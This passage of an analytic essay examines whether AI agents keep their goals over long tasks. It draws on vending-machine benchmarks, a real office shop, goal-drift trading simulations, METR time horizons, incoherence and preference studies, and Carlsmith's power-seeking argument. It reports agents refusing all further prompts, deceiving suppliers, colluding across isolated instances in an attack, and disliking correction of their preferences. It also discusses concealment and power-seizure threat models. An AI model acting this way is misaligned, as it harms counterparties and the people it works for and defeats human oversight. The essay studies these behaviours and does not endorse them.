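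The simplest way to keep an agent on its goal is for the scaffold to repeat the original instructions at every step, though the agent can still misunderstand its situation. Chen and colleagues report that the scaffold often limits the length of task an agent can finish more than the model does. A test score therefore measures the model and scaffold together.

### A simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests agents on a long job made up of easy tasks. An agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine, paying a fee of $2 a day. It finds wholesalers by searching the web, orders stock by email, sets prices, and directs a second agent that fills the machine. In the main tests, the model had access to the latest 30,000 tokens of its history and could write notes in three kinds of external memory. Each run could last up to 2,000 messages, and most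 used about 25 million tokens over five to ten hours. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times and had one person do the same job for five hours.

| | Average final worth | Worst run | Average days until sales stopped | Average days until the window was full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 | 52 |
| Person (one run) | $844 | $844 | still selling at day 67 | – |
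| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 | 33 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 25 | 111 |

The same model could do the job very well or fail completely. In its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept track of stock and average sales and worked out that it sold more at weekends, but in another run it sold nothing.

Failures usually began with a small misunderstanding. An agent would send its helper to stock the machine on the morning a delivery was expected, and the helper would report an error because the goods arrived later that day. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but many agents treated it as a crisis. In one run, Sonnet announced that the business had closed, reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a financial crime, and refused every prompt to carry on. Haiku accused a supplier of failing to deliver goods that had arrived, and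 shortened its deadline for a refund from thirty days to one second. In its worst run, o3-mini stopped using its tools and instead described its actions in words for about 1,300 messages. Some runs recovered. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure, but hundreds of messages later it reread an email, noticed the date and started selling again.

Each of these agents got one fact wrong and couldn't repair the mistake. This failure of organisation led some to conclude that the goal was out of reach and stop pursuing it, though none took up a rival goal.

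Backlund and Petersson also checked whether agents broke down because their context windows filled up. On average, Sonnet's sales stopped 51 days after its window was full, while Haiku's stopped 24 days before. Across the nine models, the correlation between the date the window filled and the date sales stopped was only 0.167. That figure depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro, whose average result equals its worst and so may come from a single run. Without that model, the correlation is 0.81. Even this wouldn't show that full windows cause breakdowns, since a model that gets through more simulated days per message will reach both dates later. Varying the window size gives better evidence. Agents built on GPT-4o mini still deteriorated with a window of 10,000 tokens, which any of these models can handle easily, and did worse with larger windows than with smaller ones. So Backlund and Petersson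 seem right to conclude that long inputs cannot be the whole explanation.

### The same job for a simulated year

Developers have since replaced all of those models. *Vending-Bench 2*, from Backlund and Petersson's company Andon Labs, tests newer models over a full simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may now try to cheat the agent, deliveries can be late, and customers demand refunds. Agents also have better tools for taking notes and setting reminders. Their score is their bank balance at the end of the year.

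In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Vending-Bench with an average of $15,515, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was second with $11,182. Later that month, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. A newer model does not always score higher, although the difference between the two Claude models is smaller than the $2,094 margin that Andon Labs gives for Opus 5.

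The balances in the two versions aren't comparable, but the models' tool use over time is more informative. In the first version, all the leading models used their tools much less after about 120 days. Andon Labs reports that in the second version, the best models use them at a steady rate all year, with no sign of deterioration. The new reminders and notes may partly explain the improvement.

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, roughly four times what Astra made. An agent could pursue profit every day of the year and still fall that far short because it negotiated badly. *AutoVend* (2026) notes that final outcomes reveal little about why agents succeed or fail, so its newer test, in which agents run vending machines at several sites, scores separate parts of the work.

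An agent can also keep to its goal as written but act in ways that an owner who took honest dealing for granted would say violate hers. The agents' instructions say that only the final balance counts, and in the September runs all three new models deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

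### A real shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an agent called Claudius that ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, with Andon Labs as Anthropic's partner. Anthropic's employees spent months looking for the agent's weaknesses, which simulated customers rarely do. Claudius's original instructions, quoted by Willison in *Project Vend*, told it to make profits by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and it had a tool for keeping notes. In the first phase, Claudius lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and let staff talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business.

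For the second phase, Anthropic moved Claudius from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It also gave the agent a customer database, a web browser, reminders, and an inventory that always showed what each item had cost. Weeks in which the shop lost money became rare. Anthropic says one of the most effective changes was making Claudius follow procedures, such as checking the likely cost and delivery time before quoting a price. The company compares these procedures to institutional memory, and they serve the same purpose as job descriptions and budgets in a human organisation. The shop's goal also stayed the same through two changes of model, because it was in the instructions.

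Anthropic had less success with a second agent, called Seymour Cash, that supervised Claudius as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. On some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Anthropic points out that both ran on the same model and had many of the same blind spots. Shared faults like these reduce the protection that redundant copies provide.

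Customers could still mislead both agents. The agents were ready to sign a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, which American law forbids, until an employee warned them. Another employee convinced Claudius that a vote on what to call the new chief executive had made a colleague named Mihir the actual chief executive. People had to step in each time. Anthropic suspects that much of the trouble came from training the models to be helpful, which made them do business like a friend who wants to be nice. If so, Claudius had two competing goals. The scaffold had to keep supplying the instruction to make a profit, but the tendency to please was trained into the model, so it could never drop out of the context window.

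In a later, more ambitious experiment, Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco at $7,500 a month, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). The company then gave $100,000 and a credit card to an agent that manages the shop and its two human employees. The rent will total $270,000 over the lease, so the agent has to earn money or Andon Labs has to keep paying. Even if the shop lasts the whole lease, its survival will depend partly on the company.

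### Pressure in a trading simulation

Arike and colleagues used a simulated portfolio manager to measure what happens when an agent's surroundings push against its goal. They divided the available shares into a profitable group with high emissions and a less profitable group with low emissions, so that an agent had to favour either profit or low emissions. They then compared each run under pressure with a run without it. If an agent put 80% of its available budget into the shares that served its goal when there was no pressure and 60% when there was, its drift score was 0.2.

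"Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents" reports tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 pairs of runs for each condition. When the instructions told the agents only to maximise profit, and emails and news urged them to cut emissions, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, meaning that even the model that drifted least moved about half of its budget away from its goal. Other versions of the instructions told the agent that profit was its "one and only goal" and that it should ignore emissions. All four models drifted to some degree, but in the hardest setting the best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel.

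Very low scores need some caution because Arike and colleagues counted any change towards the goal as zero before taking the average. Random variation in both directions would therefore look like slight drift, though it could not produce a score of 0.5.

In another setting, the agent first pursued a different goal as a means to its main one. For example, it might have to make profits until the fund reached a certain size, then switch to reducing emissions and sell the shares it no longer needed. The longer the first phase lasted, the more agents drifted from their main goal afterwards. Goal displacement in the woodland trust works in much the same way, except that foresters who depend on timber sales have a personal interest in continuing them, which the agents did not. Arike and colleagues found evidence that agents became more inclined to copy earlier patterns as their context grew, so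 a long record of buying profitable shares would make them more likely to keep doing so. The agents' stated goals changed along with their behaviour, which suggests that an overseer could have detected the drift by asking about their goals.

### Taking over from an agent that has drifted

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models. It tested GPT-4o mini again and added GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each with and without extended reasoning. Each model had to maximise profit for 30 steps under pressure to reduce emissions, with 10 runs per experiment. All except GPT-4o mini showed essentially no drift.

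The instructions were stronger than most of Arike and colleagues' instructions, and the score was different, so the two sets of numbers don't measure progress exactly. At each step, Menon and colleagues calculated

GD = 0.5 − 0.5 × (S − M) / B,

where S is the money in shares that suit the goal, M is the money in shares that don't, and B is the whole budget. An agent with 80% of its budget in the right shares and 20% in the wrong ones scores 0.2, and one that invests nothing scores 0.5. An agent that corrects itself can return to zero, because the score reflects only its present position.

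The newer models did much worse when they took over a run in which another model had already drifted from its goal. Menon and colleagues gave each model the full record of a 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, then let it continue for 10 steps with the original instructions still in place. The standard versions of Qwen3 and Gemini, which had not drifted in their own runs, mostly continued the drift. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 recovered consistently.

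In a harder version, the agent had to reduce emissions for 32 steps and then go back to pursuing profit. GPT-4o mini again did the first part, plus 10 steps of the second, before other models took over. Only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected the result within 10 steps. Most of the others put new money into profitable shares but kept the shares bought earlier. An institution could easily do the same by adopting the right policy for the future without correcting its past mistakes.

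Some of this apparent drift may have been confusion about the budget. When Menon and colleagues stated that it included shares the agent already held, GPT-5-mini went from frequent lapses to consistent success, although most other models improved little or not at all. How well a model usually follows its main instructions also did not reliably predict whether it would inherit drift. Qwen3 ranked third, behind the two GPT models, at following those instructions when a user message contradicted them, yet it inherited drift readily. Preliminary results from a simulated emergency department suggest that the effect of an inherited record depends heavily on the setting.

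A record can also lead an agent to persist with an old goal when its owner wants it to pursue a new one. Menon and colleagues had models pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed the goal in their instructions to reducing emissions. Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude consistently kept pursuing profit.

An AI agent that works for decades will go through many such takeovers, because developers replace models every year or so. The risk compounds, as it does when an institution changes directors. If there were one takeover a year and each had a 98% chance of preserving the goal, the goal would have about a 55% chance of lasting thirty years. Menon and colleagues' results don't give the actual chance per takeover, because they chose a record that had already gone wrong. A new model that received only the original instructions wouldn't inherit drift, but it would lose everything the old one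 had learnt about the job.

### METR's time horizons

The most widely quoted evidence about long tasks is METR's time horizon. METR's researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and have AI agents attempt the same tasks. They then fit a curve of the agents' success rate against the time people took. The time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%.

| Model | 50% time horizon |
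|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours |

The first four figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) and do not include a March correction that reduced the values for recent models by up to 20%. METR added the last figure in May 2026 and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Newer models have come out since, but they would also be hard to measure with these tasks, which cannot measure Mythos Preview properly.

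A 50% success rate is far too low for most purposes, and Ord's constant-hazard model gives a way to convert it into others. Under that model, the length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is

ln(1/0.8) / ln(1/0.5) = 0.223 / 0.693 = 0.32

of its 50% horizon. For 99%, the fraction is about 1/69. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would therefore have an 80% horizon of just over 5 hours and a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes.

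METR also publishes 80% horizons, so the first of these predictions is easy to check. METR originally estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons as 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25. The model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, which is fairly close. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR's first estimates were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.09, but the model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes.

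In the Weibull curve that Hamilton used, the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.32 raised to the power 1/k. Fitting the two pairs of horizons gives a k of about 0.83 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.48 for Opus 4.5. Taken literally, these values mean a falling hazard, because both are below 1, but Zhao's objection about mixtures of easy and hard tasks applies here too. The constant-hazard model is therefore a poor way to estimate how reliable the newest agents are, and the 80% horizon doesn't show whether an agent settles into a goal as it works.

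### From sixteen hours to thirty years

If time horizons keep doubling at recent rates, AI agents would reach a 50% horizon of thirty working years in 2030 or 2033. This projection starts from 16 hours in March 2026, when METR evaluated Mythos Preview. Thirty working years of 2,000 hours each make 60,000 hours, which is about 12 doublings away. Several estimates from 2026 put the doubling time at about four months, and at that rate 12 doublings would take four years. At seven months, the average over 2019 to 2025, they would take seven years. An 80% horizon of the same length would take another three or four doublings, or between one and two more years, if the ratio between the two horizons is the one METR first found for Opus 4.5.

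The projection assumes that a trend measured on tasks that take hours will continue to tasks that take a whole career. Chen and colleagues treat the trend as a measurement rather than a law, because it is disputed whether the tasks are comparable across model generations and whether they resemble real work. The result would also be hard to check, because METR would need people who had spent thirty years on its tasks.

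But even if the trend continues, we can infer little from it about how long an agent will hold a goal. The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, so an agent that worked a thousand times as fast as a person could finish a career's work in 60 hours and would need to hold its goal only that long. METR's suite also doesn't put much pressure on the agent to abandon its goal. Nobody sends the agent emails arguing for a different objective or replaces it with a successor halfway through, and the task doesn't become pointless while the agent is working on it. The horizon may therefore be rising only because agents have become better at the work.

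### Days of evidence

A long run can also test whether an agent returns to its target after an obstacle, which Soares thought essential to long tasks. Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, had GPT-6 Astra play the video game Minecraft for 141 hours. Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* reports that it got further than any other AI system had in that test. Then an explosion destroyed its best equipment, and it spent the next several hours doing little except growing potatoes. Potatoes are useful in Minecraft, but growing them for that long is not, so the agent had either lost track of its target or could no longer find a way to pursue it.

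METR's August 2026 report on the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, describes how hundreds of OpenAI's agents, meant to be isolated from one another, exchanged messages and took part in an attack that lasted days. The agents worked together towards an aim nobody had given them. This suggests that a group may be able to sustain a goal even if its members could not do so separately, but a few days of cooperation is no evidence about whether a group could sustain a goal for years.

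Under the constant-hazard model, an agent has an even chance of keeping its goal for thirty years if the yearly hazard is 2.3%. To show with 95% confidence that the hazard is no higher than that, researchers would have to observe about 130 agent-years without seeing an agent lose its goal, because exp(−0.023 × 130) is about 0.05. In principle, they could do this by observing 130 agents for a year or 47,000 agents for a day.

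The 47,000 agents would be informative only if an agent's thousandth day were no more dangerous than its first. But several of the dangers build up over time. Notes accumulate, summaries replace earlier summaries, developers retire the model, and the world changes until the instructions no longer fit it. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that an agent that retains information from earlier work changes as a test subject from one week to the next, even if nobody has announced a change. Results from its first week can go out of date while it is still running.

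A longer simulation could test for some of these dangers. At the pace of Vending-Bench 2, thirty simulated years would take between 90,000 and 180,000 messages, enough to show what happens when an agent relies on its own notes for that long. Researchers could also replace the model every simulated year and check whether the goal persists. Simulating thirty years of changes in the world would be harder, because researchers would have to think of the changes first.

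## Whether more capable AI systems are more coherent

In the trading simulation, most of the newer models kept to a goal that an older model had strayed from. If that is part of a general trend, AI systems will become more coherent as they become more capable, as the argument about wasted resources implies. Some researchers expect the opposite. Both sides have supporting measurements, but of different things.

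### Sixty entities in two rankings

In 2023 the machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, an idea he called the hot mess theory of intelligence. He observed that people, apparently the cleverest creatures on the planet, pursue conflicting goals and sabotage themselves. He also observed that when language models misbehaved, they usually seemed muddled rather than intent on some other goal.

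He tested the idea with 14 scientists he knew, most of whom had worked in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them together listed 60 machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. He did not tell them his hypothesis, and nobody ranked both qualities. Among living creatures, organisations and machine learning models alike, those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

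The raters largely agreed about intelligence, but their rankings for coherence varied widely. This was probably partly because the question combined three things: how well a single utility function explains an entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fits a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and suggested another explanation for its result. People may fail to understand clever animals, so a crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone but do more things whose purpose we can't see.

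He also pointed out that an agent could become less coherent and more effective at the same time. He treats effectiveness as roughly an agent's capability multiplied by the fraction of it that the agent applies coherently. If an agent's capability rises from 10 to 100 while that fraction falls from 80% to 30%, its effectiveness rises from 8 to 30.

### Bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced these opinions with measurements of AI models' mistakes. They gave a model the same task many times and divided its error into two parts:

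error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. A forester who always judges trees to be two metres taller than they are has a squared bias of 4 and no variance. One who is two metres too high half the time and two metres too low the other half has no bias and a variance of 4. Error incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

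error incoherence = variance / error.

The incoherence score is 0 for the forester who is always too high and 1 for the other, although their errors are equally large. Because the score is a share, it measures what kind of mistakes a model makes, not how many. A better model can therefore score as more incoherent, as model B does here.

| | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error incoherence |
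|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Model B | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Model B, averaging four attempts | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

Model B has less bias and less variance than model A, and its error is an eighth as large. Its score is higher only because its bias has shrunk more than its variance. The last row shows the effect of averaging several independent attempts, which divides the variance by the number of attempts but doesn't change the bias. Similarly, a vote among copies of an AI system doesn't correct the faults they share.

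On a single pass-or-fail test, error incoherence rises automatically as a model improves. If a model passes with probability *p*, its error is 1 − *p* and its squared bias is (1 − *p*)². That leaves a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), and dividing this by the error gives an error incoherence of exactly *p*. A model that improves from passing one time in five to four times in five therefore goes from 0.2 to 0.8. Over many tests, error incoherence can also fall as a model improves, because tests it has learnt to pass every time no longer contribute any error, and it may nearly always fail the tests that remain.

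### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues ran the experiments in the summer of 2025 on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. Newer models have since replaced all of these. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repaired software, and responded to questions about AI safety, with at least 30 attempts at each. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt, though the researchers picked this example because its variance was among the highest.

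Their firmest finding is that error incoherence rises with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it takes. Hard tasks take longer, which could account for some of this, so they also compared attempts at the same task. The longer half of the attempts had much higher error incoherence than the shorter half, although both halves were about equally successful. Lower pass rates on harder tasks can't easily explain the finding either, because they would, by themselves, reduce error incoherence.

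It is less clear that long reasoning causes the inconsistency, since a model may reason for longer because it is already confused. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, error incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4, which suggests that unusually long reasoning is at least partly a symptom of confusion.

Larger models were more accurate in every model family, but their error incoherence was not always lower. The Qwen3 models in this comparison had up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the larger ones had lower error incoherence on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, error incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed much the same pattern. In Meta's Llama 3 family, error incoherence did not rise with size even on the hardest general-knowledge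 questions.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a procedure that finds the lowest point of a mathematical function by repeatedly stepping downhill. Each trained model took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points, calculating each step from the position it had just reached. The larger models got closer to the lowest point, but their bias shrank much faster than their variance. The models did not choose their steps at random, so variance here means scatter between runs from different starting points. The researchers interpret this as the models learning which point to aim for sooner than they learnt to move towards it consistently.

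This experiment bears most directly on long pursuits, because a mistake in one step changes the position from which the model takes the next. But the task is very simple, since the valley never changes and nothing draws the model away from it. The largest model also had only 5 million parameters.

### The critique and the revision

In February 2026 a critic posted *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. The critique argues that the paper and its accompanying blog post switch between the technical and ordinary meanings of "incoherence". Its example is a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of that model's error is variance, but this is no reason to think it would fail to pursue a harmful goal. A rock, or a broken model that always gives the same answer, would count as highly coherent by the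 technical definition.

The critic also thought the paper had emphasised the wrong results on model size, since larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. The main exception was the valley experiment, where the small models missed the bottom because they couldn't follow the procedure, not because they were aiming for somewhere else. Bias of that kind is little evidence of whether a capable system would pursue a goal its makers didn't intend.

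Hägele and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that systems which optimise one fixed objective are an extremely small share of all the systems that change over time, so nobody should expect an AI system to become one without considerable effort. The critique's reply is that systems which produce grammatical English are just as rare, yet language models do it because training selects for it. I find this reply convincing but limited. Developers are already putting considerable effort into building agents that can finish long tasks, though they may not succeed.

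One of the researchers behind the paper replied, agreeing with some of the criticism. The researcher conceded that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and offered "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what the team had measured. The researcher distinguished this from how many errors a model makes and from whether the errors within a single attempt resemble one another, and also accepted that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply, especially about superintelligence.

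The revised versions use the term "error incoherence". In the new blog post, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error incoherence as "inconsistent" and call the result on long tasks their most robust finding. They also list the limits of their method, which works only where there is a well-defined right answer. They originally wrote that their results "are evidence" that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than pursuit of the wrong goal, but now call them "a piece of evidence". The paper has changed less, and its abstract still says that larger models are more incoherent in several settings and predicts that consistent pursuit of a misaligned goal will be less likely.

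A commenter on the critique defended something close to the survey's original idea, arguing that Google is far more capable now than when it had fewer than ten employees, but less coherent. The commenter judged coherence by comparing how well the company's parts work together with how well they could. By that standard, a growing organisation can become steadily less coherent while completing projects that ten people could never have attempted. Its ability to pursue long-term goals depends more on whether it can complete such projects than on how close it comes to its best possible coordination.

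### Choices between five hundred outcomes

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues studied models' preferences rather than their mistakes. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They then showed 23 language models pairs of these outcomes, each pair in both orders, and asked which outcome the model would prefer.

They then looked for a single ranking that would explain each model's choices. In their statistical model, the utility of an outcome varies from one occasion to the next around a mean μ, with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

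P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the probability is Φ(1), or 84%. The better these probabilities predict the model's actual choices, the closer the choices are to a single ranking. Unlike the utility function of the creature that only twitches, this one can fail to fit, because it has to rank a fixed list of outcomes.

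The fit improved steadily with capability, which Mazeika and colleagues measured by scores on a test of general knowledge. Cycles also became rarer. Coin tosses would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option they ranked highest more than 60% of the time.

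Mazeika and colleagues offered models a choice between $1,000 now and another sum after a delay of up to five years. More capable models discounted the delayed sum along a curve closer to a hyperbola. They emphasise that hyperbolic discounting gives considerable weight to the distant future. But it also makes an agent reverse its plans as the time to act approaches. If these choices reflect how the models would act, greater capability could make their plans less consistent from day to day, even while making their rankings at any one time more consistent.

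Larger models also showed a stronger dislike of outcomes in which their own preferences would later be reversed. An agent motivated to protect its goals would answer this way. Mazeika and colleagues caution that these answers don't show current models resisting such changes.

### Stricter tests of preferences

A ranking can fit a fixed list of choices without predicting new ones. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this by varying the outcomes. If a model prefers a restored wood to a new footpath, it should also prefer a better-restored wood to the same footpath. They took 100 outcomes from the earlier study and made seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They had models choose between every version and 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each. A model passed if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one.

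Across 16 model configurations, the average pass rate was 59.5%, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning, reached 80.1%. When the models directly compared two versions from the same ladder, they chose the better one about 97% of the time, so they had understood the ladders. Pass rates within one model family show that larger models did not reliably do better.

| | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
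|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped at every size in this family, and the smallest model with reasoning did better than the largest without it. This is consistent with the finding that errors vary more in long attempts, because Ajayi and colleagues switched reasoning on or off, while the comparison of long and short attempts used only models that were reasoning.

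The test is strict, because a model fails if its score dips even slightly anywhere in the seven versions. If a model were indifferent among the versions and its choices varied slightly at random, seven different scores would land in the right order only once in 5,040 times. A model can also pass by hardly responding to the improvements, and the curves for Opus 4.6 were notably flat. Ajayi and colleagues found that choices usually moved in the right direction, so "roughly consistent" describes the models better than "incoherent". They also warn that developers often train small models on the output of larger ones, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of size.

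*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) uses a test that can detect inconsistency even without cycles. Suppose a model chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. If it has one ranking and the same amount of random noise affects every outcome, it should choose A over C at least 80% of the time. Choosing A only 60% of the time breaks this rule without creating a cycle. Every model tested broke the rule more often than a single ranking with such noise could explain. Some violations could fit the *Utility Engineering* model, which allows more noise for some outcomes than for others, but the result suggests that language models draw on several rankings at once.

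A model's ranking may also depend on the context in which it is used. Mazeika and colleagues found that their measurements barely changed when they placed the questions after long logs of software work. But *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that a model's ranking of countries shifts with its deployment context. The software logs may have given the models no reason to answer differently, because they had little to do with the subjects of the questions, such as kayaks or poverty.

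These findings matter little if the preferences don't affect what models do. Zhou and Ackerman tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) by trying to improve models' performance with outcomes they preferred, and found no reliable effect. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Wang, Lobanova and colleagues had 20 models start on whichever task they chose. The models tended to avoid tedious work and questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome.

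When models chose between questions to answer, the more capable ones produced fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67. This partly replicates the claim in *Utility Engineering*, but some of the weaker models often chose an option because of its position. A model that always takes the first option will produce cycles when the order is random, even if it has no preferences. Without the models most influenced by position, the correlation was −0.60 for questions and only −0.25 for professional tasks, and with 13 models left, the second figure could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered results, because a cycle is inconsistent whatever produces it. That is fair for judging whether someone could exploit the model, but a model that stops favouring the first option hasn't necessarily acquired more stable values.

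The evidence that consistency rises with capability is therefore strongest for simple cycles and for comparisons that include weak models. It is uncertain whether there is any trend among the strongest models.

### Errors that accumulate

Goal persistence depends on what happens within one long run, whereas preference tests compare separate choices and error incoherence compares separate attempts. Suppose the woodland trust simulates a year of its nursery a hundred times. If in every run the agent raises native saplings until June and then switches to ornamental shrubs, it has lost its goal, but its error incoherence is zero because it fails the same way each time. Its preferences could also fit a single ranking whenever they were tested, and a test in May would not reveal the switch in June. If the agent instead misreads its instructions differently at the start of each run and sticks to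 that misreading all year, its error incoherence can be high even though it never abandons the goal it adopted.

The tasks in these studies were also short. The software repairs had a limit of one hour and 250 messages, and each answer in the *Utility Engineering* comparisons was a single letter. The tests of goal drift come closer to measuring persistence, but they weren't designed to show how persistence changes with capability.

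Hägele and colleagues observe that variance usually accumulates over a series of actions unless something corrects it, which matters for much longer periods. Suppose an agent's aim shifts by one unit each day, in either direction at random. Its typical distance from where it started grows with the square root of the number of shifts, so after thirty years, or about 11,000 days, it will be about 105 units. Halving the size of the shifts reduces this to about 52. But if the shifts stay at one unit and the agent also moves 1% of the way back to its starting point each day, its aim will typically stay about 7 units away, however long it runs.

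Over decades, a weak but steady correction can matter more than a large reduction in daily error. More capable models may be better at correcting themselves, as GPT-5.1 was when it took over from an agent that had drifted, but none of these studies measured how the rate of correction changes with capability over a long run. Correction also preserves the goal only if the agent returns to the original instructions rather than to its own latest summary of them.

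## What the answer changes in assessments of AI risk

Evidence that agents lose their goals greatly weakens some worries about AI risk and hardly weakens others, depending on how long the AI would have to keep its goal. An AI system that tried to seize power within a month would have to keep its goal only for that month, while a regime run by AI systems for a thousand years would have to keep its goal the whole time or have some way of restoring it.

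| Risk | Coherence it requires | For how long | Effect of less coherent AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast bid for power | Organisation, and persistence until the bid ends | Days to months, perhaps a few years | Each attempt is less likely to succeed |
| Patient concealment by a misaligned system | Persistence, and steady behaviour under observation | Until an opportunity comes, possibly several model generations later | Concealment becomes much harder |
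| Lock-in | Persistence of the institution as a whole | Centuries or longer | Lock-in fails unless the institution corrects errors |
| Accidents by erratic agents | Only enough organisation to act | Minutes to days | More accidents |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Very little in any one system | Decades, but no AI system has to keep a goal that long | Little effect |

(A misaligned system is one whose goals differ from those its makers intended.) The table omits preference consistency because none of these risks requires much of it.

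### The argument from power-seeking

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divides the worry about bids for power into six claims about the period up to 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, make and carry out plans, and understand what power would let them do.
2. People will have strong incentives to build such systems.
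3. It will be much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in damaging ways, costing perhaps more than $1 trillion in total.
5. This will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That outcome will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

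Carlsmith gave each claim a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true, and put the chance of all six at about 5%. A year later he raised this to more than 10%. The total is the product of the six probabilities, so it would halve if doubts about coherence halved any one of them.

Carlsmith's argument assumes less coherence than critics sometimes suppose. His planners use a model of the world to choose actions that lead to outcomes they rate highly, much as a person does when arranging a trip from New York to San Francisco. He does not assume that they maximise expected utility, or that their objectives are simple, long-term or the same in all circumstances. His argument is therefore not undermined if the coherence theorems fail to establish these things.

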